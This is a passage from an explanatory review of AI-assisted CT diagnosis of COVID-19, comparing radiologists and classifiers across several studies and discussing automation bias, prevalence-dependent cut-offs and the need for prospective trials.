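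Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does and how common COVID-19 is among the hospital's pneumonia patients. With equal numbers of COVID-19 and other pneumonias, as in the study, accepting more missed cases for fewer false alarms is worthwhile only if a missed case does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. During an outbreak, a missed case can put an infectious patient on an ordinary ward, so the harm is probably greater than that. If 10 percent of 1,000 pneumonia patients have COVID-19, the same changes mean about 8 more missed cases and 111 fewer false alarms, and the positive predictive value would rise from 30 to 48 percent. The assistance therefore looks more useful when COVID-19 is uncommon.

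The AI seems to have given the readers some useful information as well as making them stricter. Under the bell-curve assumption, unaided readers strict enough to reach 91.5 percent specificity would have had a sensitivity of about 60 percent, compared with the 71 percent they had with AI.

With AI assistance, the German radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.3 to 87.2 percent. The Chinese radiologists' accuracy rose more, from 71.9 to 75.7 percent, but was still lower than the AI's alone, and their sensitivity dropped from 69 to 60 percent. Experience made no significant difference to unaided performance, so it's unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

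Readers became faster and more confident with AI. The number of "very certain" diagnoses rose from 229 to 349, and the number rated uncertain or very uncertain fell from 254 to 96, but accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Greater confidence helps only if the confident answers are more often correct, which can't be determined here because the paper reports confidence and accuracy separately. Practice may explain some of the time saved, since every reader had already done the task once. A control group that read the scans twice without AI would have shown how much.

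### When the AI is wrong

Meng's results by stage of illness suggest that the radiologists showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer over one's own better judgement. COVNet detected 68 percent of COVID-19 cases in the early and progressive stages and 77 percent in the later ones, while radiologists working alone detected 82 and 75 percent. When the radiologists saw COVNet's answers, their sensitivity fell from 82 to 71 percent in the earlier stages, where COVNet was weaker, and from 75 to 72 percent in the later ones.

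Meng and colleagues also sorted the scans by how many readers had been right in the first round. With AI, the readers made more errors on the "clear" scans and fewer on the "difficult" ones. They take this as evidence that AI is most useful in difficult cases, but part of the pattern would appear without AI. Scans that most readers happened to get right the first time have more room to get worse on a second reading, and scans that many got wrong have more room to improve. Sorting the scans by a separate group's answers would avoid this problem.

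Whether AI advice improves a radiologist's accuracy depends on which advice the radiologist accepts. Suppose a radiologist is right about 80 of 100 scans and the AI about 76, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI will be right on about 15 scans that the radiologist gets wrong, and wrong on about 19 that the radiologist gets right. A radiologist who switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements gains 7 or 8 correct answers and loses 9 or 10. To benefit, the radiologist has to switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, for instance by recognising a sign on the scan after the AI has prompted a second look.

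Studies could measure this directly by having readers record their answer before seeing the AI's, then counting the correct and incorrect changes. In everyday use, that order would also protect the radiologist's independent opinion, though it would save less time.

### Equivocal scans and the choice of cut-off

A hospital might use AI only for scans that radiologists are unsure about. *Diagnostic Performance in Differentiating COVID-19 from Other Viral Pneumonias on CT Imaging*, a 2022 study from a Milan hospital by Rizzetto and colleagues, offers some evidence on this. The team compared three radiologists and a trainee with a classifier that feeds radiomic measurements into a small neural network. They used 220 scans, 151 from patients with COVID-19 and 69 from patients with another viral pneumonia. The readers never saw the classifier's results, so the study can't show how much those results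 would have helped them.

The readers graded each scan on the CO-RADS scale, where 3 means equivocal. The researchers then counted grade 3 in two ways.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four readers, grade 3 counted as COVID-19 | 83% | 66% | 78% |
| Four readers, grade 3 counted as not COVID-19 | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| Classifier | 79% | 78% | 79% |

Overall, the classifier was about as good as the readers. On the 43 scans that at least two readers had graded 3, it was right 74 percent of the time, while the readers were right 55 or 45 percent of the time, depending on how grade 3 was counted. This comparison favours the classifier because the researchers chose scans that the readers found hard. Still, the classifier's accuracy hardly fell on these scans, which suggests that its mistakes differed from the readers'. The COVID-19 scans dated from 2020 and 2021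 and the others from 2015 to 2019, so changes at the hospital may have helped the classifier tell them apart.

Whether it is more accurate to count equivocal (grade 3) scans as positive or negative depends on prevalence. In the Milan test, 69 percent of the patients had COVID-19, and counting grade 3 as positive was more accurate. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the same readers would be right 68 percent of the time if grade 3 counted as positive and 86 percent if it counted as negative. The two rules are equally accurate at a prevalence of about 60 percent.

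Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If missing a case does k times as much harm as a false alarm, a hospital should treat a scan as positive when the probability of COVID-19 exceeds

1 / (1 + k)

With k = 1 the cut-off is 50 percent, and with k = 9 it is 10 percent. An alert that leads only to a swab therefore needs a much lower cut-off than a decision to move someone to a COVID-19 ward. The rule works only if the probability is correct for the hospital's own patients, so staff first have to adjust the software's score for prevalence and check it against confirmed diagnoses, then repeat the check as the outbreak grows or fades.

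Software that returns only a yes or no, as in Jungmann's test, doesn't allow any of this. The European initiative's program reports probabilities, and none of its 196 test patients without COVID-19 had a COVID-19 score of 0.75 or more. A cut-off of 0.75 is therefore attractive where the disease is rare, but zero false alarms in 196 patients is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 percent. Only 63 of those patients had another infection, so the rate among other pneumonias could be nearly 5 percent. At a prevalence of 2 percent, even a rate of 1.5 percent would produce about 15 false alarms per 1,000 patients, only 20 of whom would have COVID-19.

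### Prospective evidence

The studies by Bai, Meng and Rizzetto all used stored scans, and the readers' answers had no consequences for patients. In a hospital, a radiologist knows the symptoms, the blood results and how much COVID-19 is circulating, and can answer "unsure" or ask for another test. AI might help less when the radiologist has this information and these options. It might help more if a tired radiologist with a long list of scans misses things that a volunteer in a quiet room would catch.

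Zhang and colleagues tested their system's accuracy prospectively but did not measure its effect on care. Jungmann and colleagues call for randomised trials because the software they tested would have given many patients a false positive result. Meng and colleagues also want a prospective evaluation in routine work. A randomised trial could assign scans to be read with or without AI and record how long patients waited for a decision, how many went to the wrong ward and whether treatment changed.

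If AI raises accuracy from 79.1 to 81.5 percent, as in Meng's study, a trial would need about 4,300 pneumonia patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.
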